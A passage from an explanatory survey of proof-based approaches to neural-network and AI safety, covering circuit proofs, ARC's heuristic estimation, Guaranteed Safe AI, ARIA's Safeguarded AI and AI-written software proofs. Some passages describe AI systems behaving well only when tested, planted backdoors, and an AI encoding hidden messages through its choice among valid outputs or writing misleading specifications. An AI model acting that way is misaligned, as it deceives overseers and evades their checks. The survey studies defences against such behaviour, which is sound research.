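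The sample-based search took less than a third of a second, but more than half of its circuits failed to match the network on some input close to the images used to find them. The circuits with proofs had only one to three more components on average.

The circuits were small partly because the permitted changes were small. For digits, each pixel could change by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Hadad and colleagues allowed 0.05, the average circuit grew to 28.8 of the 31 components, which explains very little. Some components may have stayed only because the verifier ran out of time. In another experiment, they also let the replacement values range over everything the removed parts could produce on inputs in the region. Circuits that researchers would have accepted after replacing the removed parts with zeros or averages held up in 33% to 63% of cases. The circuits with proofs always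 held up, but for small photographs they kept 66 of the 72 components.

Hadad and colleagues also proved limits on how small a circuit can be. Suppose the network fails without component A, and also when B and C are both missing. Every working circuit must then contain A and at least one of B and C, so it has at least two components. They collected many sets of components whose absence makes the network fail, and used a solver to find the smallest selection with a member from each set. The size of that selection is a lower bound on the size of any working circuit, like the bound from a relaxation. In some tests on digits, the circuit they had already found was that size, so no smaller one exists.

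This argument holds only if adding components never breaks a working circuit. The three ReLU units above don't meet this condition, because the third unit alone gives *x* and adding the first gives 2*x*. Hadad and colleagues proved that the condition holds if the replacement values cover a large enough range and can occur in any combination.

They measure agreement by the difference between the two networks' scores for the right label. This measure comes from empirical work on circuits, so experimenters could adopt the method without changing what they measure. The obstacle is size, since the digit network has 10,479 parameters and the smallest GPT-2 has about 12,000 times as many.

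### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues judged explanations by whether they make proofs shorter. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to give the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models were right 99.92% of the time on average. Gross and colleagues then tried to prove a lower limit on each model's accuracy over all 17 million possible inputs.

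Running a model on every input is already a proof, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and requires no understanding of the model. To find a proof that needs less computation, Gross and colleagues studied one model with the usual methods of mechanistic interpretability. They found that its attention head copies the numbers it attends to. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, so 50 gets about twelve times as much as 48. Measurements on the other 150 models matched this description.

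The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies, so Gross and colleagues could prove that a model that is right on certain simple inputs is also right on the more complicated ones built from the same numbers. The simple inputs contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Checking them takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than checking every input, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

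Still shorter proofs consider only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the rest. Understanding can improve the bounds they give. Suppose a proof bounds −10*y* + (10*y* + *z*) from below, where *y* and *z* are each 0 or 1, by minimizing the two terms separately. The minimums are −10 and 0, so the bound is −10. Someone who knows that the second term depends mostly on *y* can move its average over *z*, which is 10*y* + 0.5, into the first term. The first term is then always 0.5 and the second is *z* − 0.5, which is at least −0.5. The bound is now 0, the true minimum. With this trick, a proof of about 2²¹ operations established 70.2% accuracy on average, compared with 34.9% for a proof of about the same length without it.

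Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each model. Shorter proofs relied on more knowledge of the mechanism and gave weaker limits. Among proofs of similar length, the limit tended to be higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely. The strength of a proof can therefore be used to grade the explanation behind it. This test is stricter than patching because everything the explanation leaves out is set to its most damaging value instead of zero or an average.

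That strictness is also the main obstacle to applying the method to larger models. Suppose an explanation ignores 1,024 small errors in one layer, each either 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, most of the errors cancel and the total is usually around 0.3. Without an explanation of why they cancel, the proof must allow for a total of 10.24, which is 32 times as large. If the errors pass through two more layers of this kind, the factor becomes 32³, or about 33,000. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified several of a model's matrices separately. The proved limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, and the resulting limit on accuracy was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

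They also acknowledge that their proofs revealed nothing substantially new about the models, which had only one layer. The idea has been used more to judge explanations than to find them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which sets out criteria for good explanations in mechanistic interpretability, recommends compact proofs for grading the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by other methods.

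### Estimating by presumed independence

Gross and colleagues suggested dealing with the errors by estimating the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Christiano, had funded their project and was already working on such estimates, which its researchers call heuristic arguments. The basic rule is to presume that two quantities are independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise, and then to correct the estimate.

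Number theorists have long reasoned in this way. Near a large number *t*, about one number in ln *t* is prime. If *t* and *t* + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about 6,250 pairs of primes below a million that differ by two. But *t* + 2 is odd whenever *t* is, so both are odd half the time, not a quarter, and the estimate doubles to 12,500. Neither is divisible by 3 a third of the time, where independence would give four ninths, so the estimate falls to 9,370. Corrections for all the larger primes bring it to about 8,250. The actual number of pairs is 8,169.

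The first correction was valid, but it moved the estimate further from the truth. Someone could therefore skew the estimate by choosing which true facts to mention. The main open problem in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* is to find a general procedure that accepts sound arguments of this kind but not spurious ones.

The same reasoning applies to neural networks. For example, a small network might take two inputs, *z*₁ and *z*₂, each from a standard normal distribution, and output ReLU(ReLU(*z*₁) − ReLU(*z*₂)). Each inner unit has an average of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If the inputs are independent, the difference between the inner units has an average of 0 and a variance of 0.68. Treating that difference as normally distributed gives an estimated average output of 0.33, while the true average is 0.28. If we then learn that *z*₁ and *z*₂ are always equal, the inner units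 are equal too, so the variance of their difference is 0 and the corrected estimate is 0, which is exactly right.

An estimate of this kind doesn't rely on sampling, but it isn't a guarantee. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference from sampling with a score of +1 for numbers that have an even number of prime factors and −1 for the others. Suppose 1,000 random numbers below 2³⁰ have scores that add up to 30. Sampling gives an average score of 0.03, on the assumption that the other numbers resemble these. ARC's method presumes that the other billion scores cancel, and gives 30/2³⁰, or practically zero. The second answer is much better. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, implies that over long ranges these scores cancel about as well as random signs would.

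ARC wants to use such estimates for failures too rare to show up in tests, such as those triggered only by a particular phrase. Its researchers now work from a conjecture they call the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that for any type of network, some method that analyzes the weights is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation.

### Results for random and trained networks

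The strongest evidence for the conjecture comes from networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) track averages, variances and finer measures of dependence from layer to layer, much as in the example with two inputs. They proved that for a fixed number of layers, when the required error is small enough, their best method needs only about 1/*n* as much computation as sampling, where *n* is the number of units per layer. The proof covers the error averaged over random weights, and only in networks whose units compute polynomials.

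Their experiments used ReLU networks with 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computation. With four layers they had 10 to 100 times less, and with eight the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The method was especially good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, while that many samples would usually include no such event.

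Training gives a network structure that random weights lack, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had much less success with trained networks. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters. The ones ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For lists of two numbers, where 10 parameters are enough, the researchers divided the possible inputs into regions where the network is linear and showed that it is right everywhere except in a thin sliver. They calculated an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

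To judge whether an explanation is complete, the researchers count the coincidences it relies on. Their explanation of this network relies on 18 yes-or-no facts about the network's weights and behaviour, worth one bit each. It also relies on two pairs of quantities being equal to within one part in 2¹¹, worth 11 bits a pair, which brings the total to 40 bits. An explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the amount of selection, also in bits, that training needed to find the weights. They think this explanation plausibly meets that standard.

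A 32-parameter network for three numbers was harder, but they roughly matched sampling and believe they more or less understand it. They have not managed to explain a 432-parameter network for ten numbers that is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what several of its units compute, such as the largest number so far, but could not use this to estimate the network's accuracy. They would consider even matching sampling on this network a major breakthrough.

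The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to get further by watching a network during training and recording structure as it forms. Its researchers think studying the finished weights may not be enough, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of the code reveals anything beyond its inputs and outputs. But ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of using such structure. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has written a series about obstacles to the plan, and ARC lists the series alongside its own posts.

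In 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offered outsiders at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on the center's methods for random networks. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, calls methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

Some leading empirical researchers have gone in the opposite direction. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, listed in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind prefer partial understanding that helps with a practical problem to complete reverse-engineering. ARC released its collection of small networks after this debate. It argues that researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. The pragmatists can reply that a method that fails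 on a network with 432 parameters offers no help with the models people use now. ARC answers that language models easily do the tasks its small networks do, so anyone who hopes to understand language models completely has to be able to explain the small networks.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *returning to arc*, he describes the plan as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity by training, which he gives less than even odds. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. He thinks the safety community undervalues such work. He also thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to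 12 months.

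## Guaranteed Safe AI and machine-written proofs, from 2023

The Alignment Research Center wants to predict a network's failures by analysing its weights. Another group of researchers would leave the network unexplained and prove that each thing it does is acceptable. Several of them had reached this idea separately. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and the software engineer David Dalrymple realized how similar their plans were at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) then gave these plans a common name and structure in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The paper's 17 authors also include Seshia, Clark Barrett, who had worked on Reluplex, and Christian Szegedy, whose team had reported adversarial examples in 2013.

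### From a proposed action to a bound on harm

A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three components besides the AI itself. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that an action meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't. Most earlier specifications for neural networks concerned only the network's output, such as the label it gives a picture. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications to cover the output's consequences, which requires modelling the network's surroundings too.

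Suppose an AI system runs a small power grid with three 50-megawatt generators. It proposes switching one off for the next hour to save fuel.

1. According to the world model, demand may take any value up to 90 megawatts. Each running generator fails during the hour with probability at most one in 1,000, independently of the others.
2. The specification requires that the probability of a shortage in any hour be at most one in 100,000.
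3. The verifier considers what happens if one generator is off. The other two can supply 100 megawatts, but if either fails, only 50 remain. The probability of this is at most two in 1,000, which is far above the limit, so the verifier rejects the proposal.
4. With all three running, a shortage requires two failures. There are three pairs of generators, and each pair fails with probability at most one in a million. The bound is therefore three in a million, and the verifier approves.

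The model assigns a probability to failures but only a range to demand, so the bound has to hold for the worst demand in that range. Economists call uncertainty without assigned probabilities Knightian uncertainty.

The real-world guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a plan of *n* steps that the verifier has proved safe, using a model that is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step. The plan is then safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. If *ε* is 0.001 an hour and the grid follows its plan for a day, this is 0.999²⁴, or 97.6%. The remaining 2.4% allows for errors in the model, and is more than 300 times the probability of a shortage calculated within the model, which is at most 72 in a million for the day. A better proof would hardly change the total risk, and the value of *ε* has to come from experience because no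 proof can supply it.

The assumption that generators fail independently is a likely source of error. If one in ten failures also stopped a second generator because both used the same gas pipeline, the probability of a shortage with all three running would be about three in 10,000, which is a hundred times the proved bound.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each component by how much safety each version would provide if it worked. These are some of the levels.

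| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalize | A complete account of everything people might want |
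| Verifier | No measurable assurance | Automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses | A proved bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" classes only the top three of its eleven levels of verifier as strong. Even the weakest of these three must be able to report, after a limited amount of computing, how much of the range of possibilities it has not yet covered.

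### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that passing tests is not enough for a system that could do serious damage, though they agree that tests find faults. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Someone may also have planted a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, and a system that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

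If a self-driving car completes a million miles without a test driver intervening, the company can infer a low failure rate on similar roads. But human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them, and then the estimate no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to change its own surroundings in the same way.

Proponents of Guaranteed Safe AI compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports the use of mathematical models more than it supports proof. As Barwise pointed out, engineers trust their equations because of experience, and nobody has comparable experience with models of how an advanced AI system affects society.

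Their argument about cost is stronger. A company has to repeat its tests for every new model, but it can reuse a specification and the tools for checking it. Proof might therefore become cheaper per model, which would reduce the temptation to skip it. In the meantime, they want testing to continue alongside their approach.

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had taken a stronger position in a 2023 paper, calling provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work). In Dalrymple and colleagues' summary of the proposal, engineers would start with sensors, memory chips and processors that each come with a proof based on physics and reveal any tampering. They would then assemble these into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. Tegmark and Omohundro started with hardware because attackers had broken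 into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their chips.

They also wanted to replace neural networks, where possible, with ordinary programs that AI systems would write or extract from trained networks. Their nearer-term goals included DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

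### Four objections and Ammann's replies

Dickson (2024) criticized both papers in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used library for testing programs, also criticized them in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds had attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape and was offered co-authorship, but is not listed as an author. Nora Ammann, a co-author of that paper, replied to the critics that the approach deserves serious investment, but did not claim that it would certainly succeed or address every risk from AI.

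Both critics objected that the world model may be wrong. Dickson gave the example of the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the software fail, but the guarantee did not cover a short circuit in the computer or the physics of the landing. By one analysis, about 80% of the risk of failure in Mars missions comes from causes other than software. Hatfield-Dodds said that a world model only moves the problem, because its makers still have to convince everyone that it matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

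Ammann answers that a model can be vague and still be correct. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct at any temperature below that. The range for demand in the power-grid example works the same way. Ammann also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but three imaginary springs imitated it well enough for the robot to beat most human opponents.

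This works where someone can justify the limits, as an electricity company can from its records. The robot is a weaker example, because Ammann concedes that nobody has proved how far the springs may differ from the rubber. With people, limits wide enough to be safe may be too wide to prove anything useful, which is why Seshia and colleagues' cautious models of rush-hour traffic produced so many false alarms. Ammann accepts much of this and considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots but suitable for power grids and supply chains. The first objection therefore still holds wherever the outcome depends on what particular people do.

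Ammann would also monitor the real system and keep a backup controller ready, as Seshia and colleagues had suggested for cars. Hatfield-Dodds replied that such monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. But the guarantee depends on the model, so it makes sense to check whether the model still holds.

Harm is hard to specify, and the critics' main example was the DNA synthesizer. Hatfield-Dodds thought that proving a sequence safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson argued that predicting the effects of a new virus would require simulating all 36 trillion cells of a human body over several years. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes.

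Ammann proposed a much narrower specification. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, one would check whether any of its proteins could help it through the outer membrane of a human cell. This answers Dickson's claim about whole-body simulation, because it requires modelling only a tiny patch of membrane. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, a drawback Ammann accepts, and it would miss sequences that do harm in other ways, such as a gene for a toxin. Ammann admits that even this version is beyond current abilities.

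Dalrymple and colleagues have no specification for "harm" in general either. They warn that an AI system working hard towards its goal will tend to find cases where a simplified definition of harm differs from actual harm. One alternative is to forbid advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful, but that requires a reliable way to read its beliefs. The second objection is therefore fatal for general-purpose assistants, at least for now, but much less serious for a machine with a short list of things it must never do.

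The critics' argument about model size only partly applies to Guaranteed Safe AI. Hatfield-Dodds called the weights of a large model "completely intractable to reason about" and pointed out that proofs about exact numbers may not apply to rounded ones. The results of the verification competition support this. Ammann largely agreed, but replied that the aim is to verify what the AI proposes, using a model of the world, so the AI itself can remain a black box. In the power-grid example, the verifier never has to examine the network that suggested switching off a generator.

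World models and proofs about them can still be very large. Ammann expected AI to help write both, and noted that programs' success rate on miniF2F, a set of competition problems in formal mathematics, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. Dickson doubted that AI would help enough before it was too late. Ammann turned out to be right about proofs for software within two years. No comparable result exists for models of physical or social systems.

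The last objection is that developers will not wait. Hatfield-Dodds expected programs with proofs to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Restricting AI to tools that only answer questions would not last either, because anyone can ask such a tool which action is best, pass the answer to a robot and repeat. Ammann replied that many narrow applications could together cover many tasks, and that securing power and water systems would reduce the damage a dangerous AI could do. Guarantees might also help rivals agree on limits, since each could check the other's proof without trusting the other. These are good reasons to build verified systems, but they don't give a company with a faster, unverified product a reason to hold it back. The British programme that put the idea into practice has since reached a similar conclusion.

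### The Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research, put £59 million into a programme directed by Dalrymple, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's original plan had three parts. Researchers would create languages and software for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organization would receive £18 million to develop machine learning for a gatekeeper, which blocks any AI output that lacks a guarantee. Other teams would then try gatekeepers in energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA hoped these demonstrations would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only with a gatekeeper.

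ARIA cancelled the competition for the £18 million shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, Dalrymple explains that the competition would most likely have had no winner. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and general-purpose models seemed likely to acquire most of the necessary skills without ARIA's money. When a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", Dalrymple quickly agreed.

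ARIA then dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems such as energy grids, but let existing projects finish. One of these teams had interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA said it dropped the call because the programme had rested partly on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which had proved false. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director.

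Ammann's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves the £18 million to the tools and makes society's resilience the main aim. Ammann also judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can check it, and Ammann wants them to produce the proofs as well.

One of the tools is a kind of database for proofs. Many agents could work on copies at once, and the database could refuse a new entry unless it came with a valid proof. When two agents' changes conflicted, the database would identify the rule they had broken. People would concentrate on specifications and assumptions, and software would show them surprising consequences and counterexamples. The thesis compares its most ambitious goal to the relational model of data, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and which most business databases still use.

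Applications now start with cybersecurity. Ammann cites HACMS, an American military research programme that used verified components, including the seL4 kernel, in real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by hired testers. Under ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* call, teams build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and a separate team tries to break each product. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for power grids and air traffic control, which now send over the internet much of what they once sent over dedicated wires.

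This programme is more achievable than the original because security engineers already know how to specify much of what they want. But it no longer aims to show how to control a powerful AI system. The attacks by a separate team are a sensible addition because they may expose errors in the models and assumptions that a proof checker cannot detect.

### How AI changed the price of proof

The seL4 kernel has about 8,700 lines of code. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and about 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, one person verifies about 435 lines a year. Few organizations could afford this, and those that could had to revise the proof whenever the program changed.

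In December 2025, Kleppmann's *Prediction* argued that AI would remove this obstacle. Language models often produce plausible nonsense, but a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The model can therefore be unreliable as long as it eventually succeeds. At first, experts still had to do much of the work. Galois, a formal methods company, reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Anthropic's programming agent could complete many difficult steps but needed an expert as "project manager".

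*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recalls that Georges Gonthier's machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem, a landmark of 2005, had about 60,000 lines. In September 2026 Claude, Anthropic's language model, produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Working largely on its own, it wrote 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026).

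In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs about 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic worked with the company Theorem. The researchers included Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had earlier used explanations of small transformers to shorten proofs, and Nicholas Carlini, who had helped defeat the unproved defences against adversarial examples.

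The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing. A fuzzer repeatedly runs a small test program on different inputs and checks for crashes. Claude's task was to turn such tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs exits normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. An input of that size contains more than 500 million bits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible share of the possible inputs.

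Claude proved these statements about the compiled instructions that a processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof in total, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). A typical program has 18,000 instructions and 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). OpenNET also reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in a widely used library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory.

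The comparison with seL4 exaggerates how far the price has fallen, because the proofs establish different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. Most of the new proofs show only that a program doesn't crash, so a library for opening photographs could meet that standard even if it returned the wrong image every time. Claude proved a stronger result in at least one case, according to OpenNET, which reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression method follows the published standard.

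Other teams report similar gains, but also limits. The developers of Lean (2026) quote an engineer on Microsoft's cryptography library as saying, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify part of a language for financial contracts, in 39,000 lines. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases, but new proof strategies still needed human insight. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* (2026) found that leading models passed tests far more often than they could prove code correct.

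Specifications have become the bottleneck. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an Anthropic engineer who had Claude formalize a piece of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They considered this a good way to find bugs but not to establish that the code is correct, since a proof covers only its own model and specification. Tolmach and Klaus's company sells verification services and so has an interest in the claim, but the history of VIPER and the collision-avoidance networks supports it.

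Existing tests are one source of specifications. Anthropic's project took the properties it had to prove from fuzzing tests, and Galois' *FVSpec*, a benchmark that ARIA funded, translates 11,039 property-based tests from real Python projects into Lean statements. In a property-based test, the kind that Hatfield-Dodds's library runs, a programmer states a rule, such as that compressing a file and decompressing it returns the original, and the computer tries many inputs. The same rule can serve as the specification for a proof. But the programmer still has to think of the rule, and must also formalize the program in a way that suits the checker. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that AI-written formal models can be accurate and still very hard to prove anything about.

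A verified program can still fail in the parts its proofs don't cover. The proofs for lean-zip, a compression program, cover compression and decompression, but nobody had verified the part that reads the structure of a ZIP file. *Who watches the watchers* describes a 156-byte file labelled as containing several exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). When given this file, lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and crashed, while the ordinary, unverified unzip program handled it without trouble. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about verification but complains that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things.

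### Correct programs and safe AI systems

Anthropic's project fits the structure that Dalrymple and colleagues proposed. Its world model is a mathematical description of a processor and parts of the Linux operating system, its specification is that the program exits normally, and its verifier is a proof checker called Rocq. But the proofs are about the libraries. Rocq checks every step, so the proofs would be just as valid if Claude had been trying to sabotage the project, and they are therefore no evidence that Claude is safe.

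A correct program can still be harmful. Someone could prove that a program encrypts every file on a disk and never crashes, which would be as useful in ransomware as in a backup tool. The program's safety depends on who runs it and why, which the proof doesn't cover.

Proofs about programs would amount to a guarantee about an AI system only if those programs were its only way to affect the world. A gatekeeper is meant to ensure this. Even then, the specification may leave the AI some choice. If 1,024 delivery schedules all meet it, the AI can convey 10 bits of hidden information by picking one (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Over many schedules, it could pass a message to another system. Ammann's solution is to also require a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or refuse, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have a single correct answer, so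 Ammann would also accept a limit on how much choice the AI has.

Letting the AI write the specification as well adds a further risk. Suppose it has to write a program that sorts a list, and it specifies only that the result must be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof checker will accept a proof that it does. A careful reader would notice the missing requirement that the result contain the same items, but might not notice a similar gap in a specification of a thousand pages. Because the checker only rules out false proofs, people, or other AI systems they have reason to trust, must catch misleading specifications. Ammann accepts that how much AI can help still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and the thesis leaves open whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

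## Funding programmes compared

ARIA built its £59 million programme around proof. Other public funders have funded proofs and experiments together, and one required every project to include experiments but made proof optional. A private foundation made the largest grant, to a new organization that promises rigorous research but has not committed to either method.

### Three military programmes

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had funded the HACMS programme, started Assured Autonomy in 2017 for vehicles and other machines with learned components. Research teams combined formal verification during design with monitors that check a machine during use, much as Seshia and colleagues had proposed for cars. NNV, the tool that came fifth in the 2026 verification competition, grew partly out of this programme.

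In 2019 DARPA followed it with GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), a programme on adversarial examples. DARPA wanted a theory of what makes a model defensible, defences that work against many kinds of attack, and realistic scenarios for testing them. Despite the programme's name, its best-known products are shared software tools for attacking models and measuring how well defences work. Better attacks were clearly needed after the failures Athalye and colleagues had documented.

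DARPA announced AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) in 2024 on the premise that mathematics combined with better measurement can guarantee when a model will succeed at a type of task and when it will fail. This is more ambitious than guaranteeing robustness to small changes, because the guarantee has to cover untested tasks.

### Experiments required, proof optional

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) opened the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme in February 2023 with Open Philanthropy and its main funder, the foundation Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million for NSF to distribute to projects seeking ways to guarantee the safety of machine-learning systems. NSF planned to spend $20 million over two years.

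NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), warned that verifying a learned component for every possible input "may be difficult, if not impossible". It suggested instead establishing safety on systematically generated data from realistic but pessimistic conditions. Anyone who claimed a system met a safety specification had to provide rigorous evidence, "through analysis corroborated empirically and/or with mathematical proof".

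Although the phrase gives proof and experiment equal weight, the other rules meant that a theorem could strengthen an application but not replace experiments. Every applicant needed a plan to validate the work through simulation, prototypes and integration with actual learning systems. For the larger awards, of $800,001 to $1.5 million, the plan had to include an experiment on an actual system, or NSF would return the proposal without review.

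A team that wanted to build a warehouse robot that never hits anyone would have to explain in plain English what counts as safe and state its assumptions, for example that nobody in the warehouse moves faster than 3 metres a second. It would then need a method for establishing how far the robot meets the standard, which could be a proof, and a plan for checking the result on robots. These requirements resemble Russell and colleagues' form for a verification theorem.

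NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. This ruled out GARD's subject and much work on certified defences, although applicants could still study robustness to unusual conditions.

In the first round, NSF paid $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of just under $1 million each. This was two more projects than the call had estimated. Smaller awards were capped at $800,000, so at least three of the 11 must have been larger awards, which required an experiment on an actual system.

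Six of the 11 NSF projects mention guarantees, verification or theoretical assurances in their title or summary. One of these, at the University of Pennsylvania, aims to provide both "mathematical and empirical safety guarantees" for systems that learn by trial and error. The other five projects are mainly about detecting unusual data, supervising robots, stress testing, or balancing risk against learning. A project at the University of Virginia, for example, generates rare but realistic scenarios that make self-driving software fail, then improves the software so that it doesn't fail the same way again. This classification is rough because it depends on the wording of summaries written for the public, so a project in the second group may still produce theorems.

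Only two of the 11 projects are explicitly about generative AI. Researchers at Harvard set out to develop checks and fail-safes with theoretical assurances for systems like ChatGPT. A joint project of UCLA and the University of Illinois aims to verify and enforce constraints on models that generate sequences. Most of the others deal with robots, vehicles, power systems or learned controllers in general.

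The call set aside another $10 million for about nine awards in a second round, with proposals due in January 2024. NSF chose a second group of investigators. The call had provided for only two rounds, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists the programme as archived.

The investigators met at a workshop in Philadelphia in February 2025. According to the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu, Durrett and colleagues, 2025), most of them came from control theory, formal methods, or the study of machines that combine computers with physical parts. The organizers therefore also invited specialists in learning theory and language models. One working group listed the familiar weaknesses of formal verification and testing, and added that monitors have no correct answer to compare against while a system is running.

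Alur and colleagues argue that governments should fund this research because safety is hard to turn into revenue, so AI companies give it lower priority. This argument is stronger for general methods than for safety work on a particular product, since a company that sells a dangerous product risks lawsuits and lost customers.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, took a broader approach. Its chief scientist is Geoffrey Irving, who with Christiano and Amodei proposed AI safety via debate. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. For comparison, Open Philanthropy spent around $12 million on technical alignment in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

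Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the fund's 11 research areas in UK AISI's order, from most theoretical to most empirical:

1. Information theory and cryptography
2. Computational complexity theory
3. Economic theory and game theory
4. Probabilistic methods
5. Learning theory
6. Evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error)
7. Cognitive science
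8. Interpretability
9. Benchmark design and evaluation
10. Methods for post-training (further training of a finished model) and for drawing out what it can do
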